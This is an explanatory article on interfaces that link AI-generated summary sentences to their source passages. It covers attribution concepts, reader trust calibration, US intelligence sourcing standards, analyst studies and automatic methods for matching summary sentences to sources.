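# Linking AI-generated summaries to their source passages: display design, verification and trust

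## What a provenance display is and when trust is calibrated

A provenance display is an interface that links the statements in an AI-generated summary to passages in the source text. A reader who doubts a sentence can follow its link and check whether the passage supports it. *SmartBook* (2023) presents an early example, a system that drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts from news articles. Its developers gave the language model GPT-4 the five most relevant extracts for each question and told it to summarise them with citations. Links in the report took the analyst to the articles. Some displays also colour each link by the kind of match, such as a quotation or a paraphrase, and some mark the source material that the summary left out.

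### Extractive and abstractive summaries

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summary keeps the source's important information but puts it in the summariser's own words (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*). Language models can produce both. *LFOSum* (2024), a study of summarising long opinion texts, gave a model a list of retrieved sentences and had it either pick the most relevant one or write new text from the list.

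Links between a summary and its source need to be reconstructed only when the summary uses new wording. A program that copies the fourteenth sentence of a document can store the number 14 beside it, and the display can print that number. A language model that writes new text leaves no such record of where each phrase came from, so someone must work out the links afterwards by comparing the summary with the source. The model can instead write citations as it goes, but those are generated text as well and can be wrong.

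Many summaries mix copying and rewording. *Where did you get that?* (2025) is about tracing summaries for analysts back to their sources, and its notes label machine-written sentences about cyber threats as "abstractive" or "hybrid". Several notes record content that is missing from the source sentences attributed to it. Another describes a summary sentence that has only "incidents" where the fuller phrase was "incidents involving landing URLs", a slip that a reader could easily miss.

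### A small worked example

Take an invented incident report of five sentences:

1. "Attackers likely entered the network through a stolen password."
2. "Three servers were affected."
3. "Two of the servers held payroll records."
4. "Staff reported no outage."
5. "An earlier report had blamed a software flaw."

A language model summarises it in three:

- A. "Three servers were affected."
- B. "Attackers highly likely entered through a stolen password."
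- C. "The attackers demanded a ransom."

Sentence A copies source sentence 2. Sentence B rewords source sentence 1 and turns "likely" into "highly likely". Sentence C has no basis in the source, and source sentences 3 to 5 go unused.

Each summary sentence here makes one claim, meaning a single checkable statement. If the model had written that the attack hit three servers and that two of them held payroll records, the sentence would contain two claims, and a well-designed display would link them separately to source sentences 2 and 3.

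### Support and influence

A passage supports a claim if someone who accepts the passage should accept the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test this by putting "According to P", where P is the passage, in front of the statement and asking whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the result. "According to the incident report, three servers were affected" passes. The ransom claim fails outright, and sentence B fails because a person can accept that a stolen password is the likely route without accepting that it is highly likely.

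The test works only on statements that make sense on their own. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who and when, so Rashkin and colleagues first expand it to say that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 then supports the claim, even though the hearer has to subtract to get his age. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to establish support: an exact match, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, where the claim follows from the passage.

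How much a hearer may add from general knowledge is a judgement call. In another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures refer to the cinema versions.

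Support is also separate from truth. If investigators later find a fourth affected server, source sentence 2 still supports sentence A, but both are wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality to other checks.

A passage influenced a sentence if removing or changing the passage would have changed what the model wrote. Worledge and colleagues call support "corroborative" attribution and influence "contributive" attribution, but their contributive attribution concerns training data. They compare a model with one trained without the document in question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the text that a user supplies with a request. It deletes parts of that text and measures how much less probable the model's original wording becomes.

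Sentence B shows that a source passage can influence a summary without supporting it. Source sentence 1 does not support sentence B as worded, but the stolen password presumably came from there, and deleting source sentence 1 would probably remove the password from the summary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this kind of case as a reason to trace influence. When a model distorts a passage, a search for influential passages should find it, even though a search for supporting passages may find nothing.

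A passage can likewise support a sentence without detectably influencing it. Suppose the incident report gave the number of servers twice. Either passage would support sentence A, but deleting one might not change the summary, since the model could still draw on the other. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that information the model absorbed in training can also mask a passage's observable effect. An influence score is therefore specific to the model and the text it was given. Support, as Worledge and colleagues point out, does not depend on which model wrote the sentence. A reader deciding whether to repeat sentence B needs to know whether the source supports it; influence helps to explain how the sentence went wrong.

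### Hallucination, coverage and omission

A hallucination is summary content that the source contradicts or does not support. Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the document does not contain. Paraphrases and sound inferences are not hallucinations. A summary sentence that put the number of affected servers at five would be a hallucination because the source contradicts it. The ransom claim is a hallucination because the source does not support it.

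Sentence B is harder to classify because definitions of intrinsic hallucination differ. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) uses a narrower definition, which requires the summary to contradict the source, for example by changing the year of an earthquake from 2020 to 2015. "Highly likely" does not contradict "likely" in that way, so sentence B is merely unsupported at the strength stated. Sentence B does count as an intrinsic hallucination under Maynez and colleagues' broader definition, because it distorts something in the document. If a display's only labels for faulty sentences were "contradicted" and "no match", neither would describe sentence B well.

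Unsupported content can still be true. Maynez and colleagues discuss an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection for the London mayoral race that never mentioned the year of the election, which one model correctly gave as 2016. They argue that such additions are acceptable when factual, since human summarisers also draw on background knowledge. However, most additions in their data were false. Annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles, each summarised by four systems and a journalist. The researchers reported hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information absent from the article, were wrong. These rates don't show how current systems perform, because the models date from 2020 or earlier and were trained on journalists' opening sentences, which often contained facts absent from the article.

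The stricter standard is more useful for a provenance display because a reader who finds no passage supporting the ransom claim knows to look for evidence elsewhere, whether or not the attackers demanded a ransom.

Coverage is the share of the source material that the summary represents. The example summary draws on two of the five source sentences, or 40%, counting source sentence 1 even though sentence B overstates it. Worledge and colleagues define coverage instead as the share of the output that has a valid source. By their definition, the summary scores one in three, because only sentence A is fully supported.

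Low coverage is not a fault in itself, because a summary is meant to leave things out. An omission is source material that the summary left out but the reader needed, so what counts as an omission depends on the reader. Someone who has to warn employees about stolen personal data needs the sentence about payroll records. An analyst weighing the stolen-password explanation needs source sentence 5, because the software flaw it mentions is a rival explanation. For either reader, it may be safe to leave out that there was no outage.

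### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See's review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not determine. For example, an analyst with ten minutes until a deadline may forward sentence B despite doubting it.

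Both too much and too little reliance cause problems. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits.

Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They add "resolution", how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity", how far trust attaches to particular parts of the automation or particular moments. A reader of summaries needs all three. If a system gets 80% of its statements right, a reader who feels 80% confident in every statement has the right overall level of trust but still cannot tell whether to trust the server count more than the ransom claim. For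 a summary, trust calibration is therefore how closely a reader's trust in each statement tracks whether that statement is correct.

Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong statements that a reader accepts, and underreliance as the share of correct statements that a reader rejects. Suppose a summary makes ten statements, and the source supports eight of them. Ana accepts all ten. Ben accepts seven of the correct statements and one of the wrong ones.

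| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Statements accepted | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overreliance | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Underreliance | 0 of 8 (0%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Right decisions | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ana and Ben have the same overall accuracy, but only Ben's decisions help show which statements are wrong. Caution alone doesn't explain his result, because a reader who accepted eight statements at random would on average show 80% overreliance and 20% underreliance, and Ben does better on both. Whether his pattern is preferable to Ana's depends on the stakes, since he accepts one fewer false statement than she does but also rejects a true one.

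*Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats such decisions as a problem in signal detection, the statistical study of how well people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate is how often a person follows correct advice, and the false alarm rate is how often they follow incorrect advice. Ana has 100% on both, while Ben has a hit rate of 87.5% and a false alarm rate of 50%. Comparing the two rates separates a person's general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. Ana shows none of that ability because she accepts everything. A new display that made Ben accept everything would raise his hit rate to 100% but also double his false alarm rate.

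Even acceptance is an imperfect sign of reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a person may agree with an AI's output because they already thought the same. Someone who had worked on the incident would accept the server count without relying on the summary. Researchers often deal with this by asking for people's own answers before showing them the advice. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 did so. The method suits tasks with a definite answer, but Raees and Papangelis note that generated text often has none. For example, a reader of sentence B might reasonably accept that a password was stolen but reject the word "highly".

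Average trust ratings are an even weaker guide. Suppose readers rate their trust in each of the ten statements from 1 to 7. With no display, they give the eight correct statements a 5 and the two wrong ones a 3, for an average of 4.6. With display P, they give every statement a 6, for an average of 6.0. With display Q, they give correct statements a 6 and wrong ones a 2, for an average of 5.2. Comparing averages would favour P, even though readers using P no longer trust correct statements more than wrong ones, as they did with no display.

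*Trust Calibration as a Function of the Evolution of Uncertainty* (Boley and Sun, 2022), a survey of tools for visual data analysis, reports that trust is high when there is little uncertainty and the analyst knows it, but also when there is uncertainty the analyst has not noticed. A high rating for sentence B could come from a reader who followed its link, saw that the summary and the source both mentioned a stolen password, and moved on. A closer reader would notice the added "highly" and trust the sentence less, so a display that works as intended may lower the average trust rating for a flawed summary.

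*Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesised that high trust goes with accepting wrong recommendations and low trust with rejecting correct ones. If so, shifting average trust would reduce one error and increase the other. Detecting this tradeoff requires measuring both error rates. On overreliance alone, a reader who rejected all ten statements would have a perfect score. Yet 13 of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance.

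## What analysts need in order to verify a claim

In the United States, an analyst who turns an AI-generated summary into a published intelligence report must follow sourcing rules that were written before such summaries existed. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, issues these rules as numbered directives. Directive 206 covers citation, and Directive 203 sets standards for analysis.

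### What a citation must contain

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) dates from January 2015, and the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still gives that version. The directive requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source directly, and whenever a judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on one. The endnote gives the source's producer, title and date, an identifier that leads to it unambiguously, and a page number where there is one. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. An AI-generated summary will rarely qualify, so the analyst has to find the document behind it.

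A reader who opens the source should see at once why it is relevant. If the relevance isn't clear, for instance because the source makes sense only alongside another one, the analyst must explain the connection. The same problem arises when a provenance display links one claim to two passages, since each may look irrelevant until the reader has seen the other. ODNI also separates background reading from evidence. Analysts may list supplementary material, but they put it after the other endnotes and give a reason for each item. A display that used identical links for evidence and background would make the two hard to tell apart.

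After finding a passage, analysts still need to judge its source, which may be poor. They therefore write a "source descriptor", a short account of whatever affects the source's credibility, such as its age, possible bias or access to the events. ODNI also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a group, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most to the key judgments, and which corroborate or conflict with one another. A row of links cannot replace that statement, because three links may lead to three articles that all repeat one original report.

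In a crisis, an agency may publish a report without full citations, but it must reissue the report with full sourcing within 30 days. For a source that may change or vanish, such as a web page, the agency must keep a record for at least a year.

ODNI has since issued a supplementary standard, signed in December 2024, on how agencies must cite open-source and commercial data, including services that use AI, Federal News Network reported. The standard also covers how analysts should document their use of an AI tool, according to Pangea Research. A note that a tool wrote a sentence does not show where the content came from, so the analyst still needs the source passage.

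### How certain a claim may sound

*Analytic Standards* (ODNI Directive 203, 2015) assigns fixed meanings to terms that express likelihood. Analysts must use one of two sets of terms, and a report that mixes the two sets must include a disclaimer.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
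| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Suppose the analyst who wrote the invented incident report from the previous section followed the directive. "Attackers likely entered the network through a stolen password" would then mean a probability of 55–80%. The AI-generated summary changed "likely" to "highly likely", which is in neither of the directive's sets of terms. A reader would probably take it to mean "very likely" or "highly probable", which stand for 80–95%. In a news article, "likely" has no agreed range, so a display can only show the reader the original word.

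Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment, so an analyst can have high confidence that something has only an even chance of happening. ODNI forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A language model that shortens a careful report could easily merge the two statements into one sentence, and a source passage would still support each half.

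Analysts must also separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. The number of affected servers is information, but the claim that the attack came through a stolen password is a judgment. If a summary dropped "likely", that judgment would read as a reported fact. Analysts must also assess plausible alternative hypotheses and acknowledge significant evidence against their conclusions. In the incident report, that evidence includes the earlier finding of a software flaw. Readers would not discover it by following a link from the password claim to its supporting sentence.

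Intelligence professionals appear to value these standards. The 108 surveyed in *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence* (Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin, 2022) strongly endorsed all of them.

### Turning the standards into a checklist for software

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST), devised by a group from a 2019 public-private exchange programme, applies the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203 to AI tools. An evaluator scores a tool from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard: sourcing, uncertainty, the distinction between information and judgment, analysis of alternatives, relevance to the customer, logical argument, consistency over time, accuracy, and visualisation.

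*PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a design method built around this checklist. The design team decides what the tool should do, sets a target score for each item and sketches features that might help the tool reach it. People outside the team then score mock-ups of the whole tool. After revisions, the team builds a working prototype and repeats the evaluation with likely users.

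Cohen and colleagues tried the method on READIT, a tool that summarises text for intelligence reporting. They designed a "High-MAST" version to score as well as possible on every item and a "Low-MAST" version with only the functions the task required. The original design summarised social media posts by extracting sentences. Its High-MAST version put the raw posts beside the summary, flagged possible disinformation, and warned users when doubtful data called for a different summary. The 43 participants, recruited online, watched a walkthrough of one version but could not use it. Those who saw the High-MAST version gave higher scores on every item except customer relevance and reported more trust.

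Those viewers weren't analysts, and the team had no suitable dataset for building the tool. The team redesigned READIT to produce abstractive summaries of fictitious news reports, which users had to search for signs of a terrorist attack. PEGASUS, a 2020 model that current systems have long surpassed, generated the summaries. In the new High-MAST version, users could click on a summary to see the raw text. They could also filter and compare topics and read about the technology.

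This time 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security each used one of the two versions. High-MAST again scored better on average on every item except customer relevance. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in trust only for "purpose", which concerns people's understanding of why the system exists. The High-MAST group took ten minutes longer on average to finish the task.

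Those extra minutes might reflect careful checking or just more panels to look through. Cohen and colleagues caution that higher MAST and trust scores do not necessarily mean better performance. They also estimated which features were associated with higher trust. A rise of one standard deviation in the scores tied to the tab describing the platform was associated with a rise of 0.68 points in purpose ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.33 points for the panel that showed documents and summaries. With 23 participants these estimates are rough, but they raise the possibility that describing a tool can increase trust without helping anyone check a claim.

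### What analysts say about following links

In *SummShaper*, Harrison, Evans and colleagues looked more closely at how analysts check claims. They built two prototypes at a 2024 summer conference that the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences hosted at North Carolina State University. The earlier one, SumSifter, addresses the difficulty of finding the line that supports a claim. An analyst may have to check every claim in a summary against the source, but search tools usually link a citation to a whole web page.

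SumSifter cuts the source document into chunks and numbers each sentence. It then prompts a language model to summarise the numbered text and cite the source sentences it used by number. The interface shows the summary on the left, with the numbers as clickable citations, and the source on the right. When an analyst clicks a citation, the source scrolls to centre the cited sentence, and a line appears between the citation and the passage.

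The two-pane view makes a wrong number cheap to discover, since the analyst lands directly on the cited sentence and can compare the wording.

Five analysts tried SumSifter over about a week. Each received a short tutorial and five summaries of different lengths, in random order, and was invited to comment. The researchers had planted two invented statements in each of three of the summaries. One was that the conference would produce an AI able to predict geopolitical events with 90% accuracy, and another was that researchers had to publish in a dedicated conference journal. The analysts' written feedback ranged from 11 to 769 words.

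Harrison and colleagues report that analysts mentioned the invented statements "in many instances". Five analysts had six planted statements each, for a total of 30 chances to notice one, but the researchers don't report how many they caught. The study also had no comparison group without links. The examples are fairly conspicuous, and someone who catches a made-up forecasting machine might still miss a change from "likely" to "highly likely". The study is more useful for what the analysts wrote about the links.

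One analyst liked being able to check a summary sentence against its source but found the links "a bit distracting to the overall readability of the summary" and suggested hiding them until the reader hovers over the text. Another had trouble with sentences that had several citations, because it was unclear which source supported which part without reading more of the document. Linking each claim separately would fix this but add even more links to the summary.

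The analyst who raised the problem of multiple citations also suggested reducing the clutter by letting readers click on a sentence to request its source. Developers could then learn from the clicks which kinds of sentence analysts want to check. The drawback is that readers have to doubt a sentence before they request its source, and they may not doubt a false sentence that reads fluently.

Some comments went beyond the layout. One analyst complained of citations to irrelevant or redundant excerpts, a problem similar to the notes in *Where did you get that?* about content missing from the attributed sentences. Another felt that a lot of information was missing and wasn't confident that the summary captured the key points. For systems that search a collection before summarising, an analyst wanted to see which sections the system had retrieved and why. Without that information, a reader can't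 tell whether a fact is missing from the summary because the model left it out or because the search never found it.

Later feedback sessions with analysts and experts led the project to focus on editing summaries. The resulting prototype, SummShaper, provides a summary of each document and a global summary of them all. An analyst selects some text and picks a command from a small toolbar, much as one would make a word bold. "Simplify", for example, sends the selected text to a language model with a stored prompt and adds the answer to the summary. Analysts can also save their own prompts, such as one that drafts an email asking a colleague to review a machine translation and fills in the passage, its source and the analyst's comments.

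Harrison and colleagues present SummShaper as a design idea and have not evaluated it. Sentences in its global summary link to documents, which is less precise than SumSifter's citations to single sentences. Each command that rewrites text may also change a claim's meaning, so a display would have to recompute the links after every edit.

### How checking changes with familiarity

*SmartBook*'s developers interviewed ten analysts with government or military experience before settling its design. Eight judged an AI system much as they would a colleague, by whether it gave dependable information, explained its reasoning and relied on verifiable facts. Four of the ten wanted substantial control over the system, including the choice of sources, while the other six were content to review its output as they would a junior colleague's work. In later design sessions, the analysts worked through storyboards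 and a practice report, and asked for data they could trace to its source.

The *SmartBook* interface lets an analyst go from a part of the summary to the claim behind it, and from there to the surrounding text in the news article. It also shows information about the publisher, including an outside rating of its political bias.

The same ten analysts then tried the system, as did two decision-makers from Canadian government boards. Participants explored questions they chose themselves before someone walked them through the path from a question to its sources. The analysts scrutinised the sources and claims closely at first, but checked the sources less as they grew used to the system. Eight of the ten agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. Three felt they needed to do further research before trusting it, while three did not. Two said that their trust depended on how much harm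 a mistake could cause.

An automated evaluation by the *SmartBook* team suggests that the system was not reliable enough to justify less checking. Although 97% of summary sentences had a citation, the cited text fully supported only 69.2% of sentences, and only 64.7% of the citations were relevant. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text supports another, made these assessments and may have erred in some cases. The summaries came from language models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so the rates are weak evidence about newer systems. The analysts' reduced checking is still a concern given these rates, because the team did not measure whether it led them to miss more errors.

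The decision-makers mostly read the summaries. They recognised the value of seeing where information came from but ranked this below getting the information quickly and in a suitable format. If they are typical, checking falls mainly to the analyst, since the official who receives the report may never open a link.

Links also don't show readers what a summary leaves out, a problem that only became apparent when someone edited the text. A senior analyst with ten years' experience revised 94 *SmartBook* summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst deleted only 2.3% of the text but added 49.6%, and left 15% of the summaries unchanged. The analyst classed more than half of the remaining summaries as incomplete and 18.6% as containing inaccurate information. The developers suggest that incompleteness can be seen as caution, but it is harder for a reader to catch than an inaccuracy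 because a missing fact has no sentence to click on. This analyst could judge completeness only because the researchers supplied the extracts that the model had worked from.

### Six things a display should let an analyst see

Taken together, the directives and the studies point to six needs, which the incident report can illustrate:

- The exact location of the evidence. Directive 206 asks for a page number, but SumSifter's users could jump to a sentence, and they wanted to know which part of a summary sentence each passage supported.
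- The context around the passage. "A software flaw" means something different once the reader sees that an earlier report had blamed it.
- The quality of the source, including who wrote it, when, and how they knew. The analysts who tried *SmartBook* began by checking whether its sources were authentic.
- Conflicting evidence, such as the software flaw, shown next to the password claim even though it does not support that claim.
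- Hedges as the source worded them, so that "likely" stays "likely" and a judgment does not turn into a fact.
- Omissions, such as the payroll records on two of the servers. For a summary of many documents, the analyst also needs to know which passages the system retrieved.

The case for showing conflicting evidence and preserving hedges comes mainly from ODNI's standards. The analysts raise neither point in their published comments on SumSifter, but the test summaries may have given them no reason to, since the researchers planted whole invented statements rather than altered hedges.

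Few analysts have been consulted about the other needs either. SumSifter involved five, *SmartBook* ten and the working version of READIT 23, or 38 in all. The *SmartBook* group came from military intelligence and the researchers' own contacts, because confidentiality agreements made recruitment difficult. Seven of the ten rarely used language models at the time, so their early scepticism may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Mandel and colleagues' larger survey was about the standards, not AI-generated summaries. Older research is of limited help because many studies didn't use real analysts. *Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (Block, Bookner and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work on how analysts handle information and found that researchers had often studied people with no professional experience of intelligence instead.

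## Matching summary sentences to source passages, and how often the match is right

A program can link a summary to its source by comparing the two texts after the summary is written, by having the model add citations as it writes, or by choosing passages first and making the model write from them. The invented incident report is short enough to work through several of these methods by hand.

A link can fail because it leads to the wrong passage or because the right passage doesn't support the claim. A link from sentence B, "Attackers highly likely entered through a stolen password", to source sentence 1 fails in the second way because sentence B adds "highly". In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, Suhara and Alikaniotis study the first problem. They annotated the source sentences that hold a summary's essential information and compared automatic methods of finding them.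 A method could do well on that test and still give the reader of sentence B the false impression that the source supports it.

### Word overlap

The simplest method counts shared words. For a summary sentence c and a source sentence s,

overlap(c, s) = (words in c that also occur in s) / (words in c)

Sentence B has eight words, and all of them except "highly" occur in source sentence 1, which gives 7/8. Sentence C, "The attackers demanded a ransom", has five words. It shares "the", "attackers" and "a" with source sentence 1, which gives 3/5, although nothing in the report mentions a ransom. The full set of scores is:

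| Source sentence | A (three servers) | B (stolen password) | C (ransom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers likely entered the network through a stolen password. | 0 | 7/8 | 3/5 |
| 2. Three servers were affected. | 4/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Two of the servers held payroll records. | 1/4 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 4. Staff reported no outage. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. An earlier report had blamed a software flaw. | 0 | 1/8 | 1/5 |

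The highest score in each column marks the best candidate for a link. Every column here has one, including the column for the invented ransom, so the program also needs a cut-off below which it shows no link. Each choice of cut-off gets something wrong:

| Cut-off | Sentences linked | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A, B, C | The ransom claim gets a link to a sentence about a password. |
| 0.7 | A, B | Sentence B looks as well sourced as sentence A, despite the added "highly". |
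| 0.9 | A | Sentence B has no link, so the reader loses the passage that would expose the change. |

A faithful paraphrase scores lower than the invented ransom claim. "Intruders probably got in using a stolen passcode" keeps the source's level of certainty but shares only "a" and "stolen" with source sentence 1, so it scores 2/8. Any cut-off low enough to link this paraphrase would also link the ransom claim.

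Counting pairs of adjacent words helps with the ransom example. Sentence C shares no word pairs with source sentence 1, while sentence B shares four of its seven. The faithful paraphrase still shares only one pair in seven. The false statement "Staff reported an outage" scores higher, with one pair in three, because it copies the opening of the sentence it contradicts.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, describe overlap scores as the earliest method of checking summaries. The best known is ROUGE, a family of measures that count shared words and word sequences. Researchers later turned to measures of meaning, then to entailment models, and most recently to language models used as judges.

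### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (√(u₁² + … + uₙ²) × √(v₁² + … + vₙ²))

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If a summary sentence has the embedding (3, 4) and a source sentence has (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the cosine is 0.96. A second source sentence at (4, −3) would have a cosine of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the program would link the summary sentence to the first source sentence.

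Xu and colleagues' system computes the similarity between each source sentence and each summary sentence. It stores the results in a grid like the overlap table above, with one row per source sentence and one column per summary sentence. A 400-sentence source and a ten-sentence summary would need 4,000 comparisons, which take little computation because the system calculates each sentence's embedding only once.

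Embeddings can recognize paraphrases that word overlap misses. "Passcode" and "password" have similar meanings, so the faithful paraphrase should score well. But Sentence B should score well too, since one added adverb barely changes what the sentence is about. "Staff reported an outage" and its opposite should also score as similar. A high cosine similarity is good evidence that two sentences share a topic, but much weaker evidence that one supports the other.

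### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a passage and a statement and estimates three probabilities: that the passage supports the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. A program can link each summary sentence to the source sentence with the highest probability of supporting it. With a perfect model, sentence A would get its link and sentences B and C would get none. Those results would be correct about support, but a reader of sentence B would not be shown source sentence 1, just as with the strict cut-off. A display can avoid this by using embeddings to find the passage and an entailment model to check whether it supports the summary sentence.

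Summary sentences that combine several facts are harder to match. Source sentences 2 and 3 together support "Three servers were affected, two of which held payroll records", but neither does alone. A model that compares the summary sentence with one source sentence at a time will rate both pairs as neutral.

*Where did you get that?* reports that SummaC consistently scored extractive summaries highest. SummaC applies an entailment model to pairs of source and summary sentences and combines the results into one score for the whole summary. To find out why extractive summaries scored highest, the researchers removed source sentences one at a time, starting with the most neutral, and recalculated the score. An extractive summary's score depended on only as many source sentences as the summary contained. The scores of rewritten summaries depended on more of the source, and no single source sentence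 strongly entailed any one summary sentence. Rewritten summaries therefore scored low even when they might have been sound. The researchers decided against using SummaC alone and matched individual sentences instead.

### Asking a language model to map the claims

A language model can read the summary and the numbered source together and return a list of matches. The task is to split each summary sentence into claims, find passages for each claim, and judge whether the passages support or contradict it. Xu and colleagues' system takes these steps in this order. Splitting deals with the combined sentence about servers and payroll records, and would also help the SumSifter analyst who had trouble with several citations on one sentence.

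The instructions can also include a question about how the claim differs from the passage. For sentence B, a good answer would point out the added word "highly". A program could request the match type at the same time. The TROVE dataset tests how well match types are identified.

These answers are generated text, so they need checking too. A program can easily confirm that a quoted passage occurs in the source and discard it if it doesn't, but confirming that the passage supports the claim requires another model or a person. In a check of Traceable Text, a display that links individual phrases, 129 of 159 links (81%) were fully correct.

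### Citing while writing, and selecting before writing

SumSifter's model cited numbered source sentences as it wrote the summary. This takes only one request and no separate matching step. However, the model can cite the wrong passage, or cite the right one for a sentence that claims more than the passage supports. A link also can't be more precise than the unit of text that is numbered. In ALCE, a widely used 2023 version of the method, each number refers to a whole document.

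Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reverse the order of work. In the first step, a model copies out the stretches of source text that the summary should use. A program looks for each stretch in the source by exact matching and drops any it cannot find. Next, the model sorts the stretches into ordered groups, one for each sentence of the summary. It then writes the sentences one by one. In their notation, the model looks for the sentence sᵢ₊₁ that maximises

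p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

where s₁ to sᵢ are the sentences already written and Cᵢ₊₁ is the next group of selected stretches. The earlier sentences are there for the sake of flow. When the researchers left them out, about 30% of the 113 sentences they examined became less cohesive, mostly because references such as pronouns no longer fitted.

For the incident report, the first group might contain "Three servers were affected" and "Two of the servers held payroll records". The model would combine these into one sentence, and the display would link that sentence to both passages without searching for them.

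Human judges compared ALCE with a variant of this method that plans and writes in a single request. An early version of Google's Gemini generated the text for both. The judges assessed multi-document summaries and long answers to questions.

| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check | Average length of cited text per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, ALCE | 89.3% | 47 seconds | 844 tokens |
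| Summaries, selecting first | 79.9% | 22 seconds | 75 tokens |
| Answers, ALCE | 87.6% | 59 seconds | 2,153 tokens |
| Answers, selecting first | 94.4% | 35 seconds | 48 tokens |

Selecting first roughly halved the checking time in both tasks, but it improved support only for answers. For summaries, the share of supported sentences fell by more than nine percentage points. *Where did you get that?* describes the method as improving citation accuracy, but these results don't support that claim for summaries.

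Part of the drop comes from a stricter test, because a whole article is more likely to contain a sentence's facts than a stretch of 75 tokens is. Slobodkin and colleagues found that about 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and that the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the highlight or in an adjacent one. A display that shows a few lines around the highlight would let readers find many of those details. It would not help with the rest, where the model had written more than its passages justified.

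Choosing a passage before writing the summary sentence doesn't guarantee that the passage will support it. A model given "Attackers likely entered the network through a stolen password" can still change "likely" to "highly likely". The method also doesn't establish which text influenced the summary, since the model sees the text around the selected passages too. It is slower and uses more computing than writing the summary in one step, and a poor choice of passage can carry through into the final summary.

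### What analysts made of automatic links

The most detailed evidence on links for intelligence work comes from *Where did you get that?*, a study by the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences and the Center for Computing Sciences of IDA, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The researchers did the work in 2023 and published it in 2025. They used three sets of texts:

- TAC 2011: news articles in groups of ten on one topic, with human-written summaries.
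- Cyber Threat Intelligence: reports on cyber attacks, which the researchers summarised one at a time.
- CrisisFACTS: snippets from Twitter, Reddit and news sites about disasters such as fires and floods.

The first experiment used human-written summaries from TAC 2011 to compare two ways of choosing links: an entailment model, RoBERTa-large, and cosine similarity between Sentence-T5-XXL embeddings. In one task, analysts saw a single linked sentence with its neighbours on either side, but were told to judge only the linked sentence. In the other, they saw the three best matches. Three analysts each judged 30 summary sentences per condition, for a total of 90 judgments per condition.

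The analysts rated the embedding links higher in both tasks, but the embedding model was also much larger than the other model, so the result may be due as much to size as to method. Three sentences appeared to give better support than one, which is expected because the group counts as full support if any of the three is sufficient. The labels also differed, since "support" with one sentence meant that the passage backed some or all of the summary sentence, while with three the annotators separated full from partial support.

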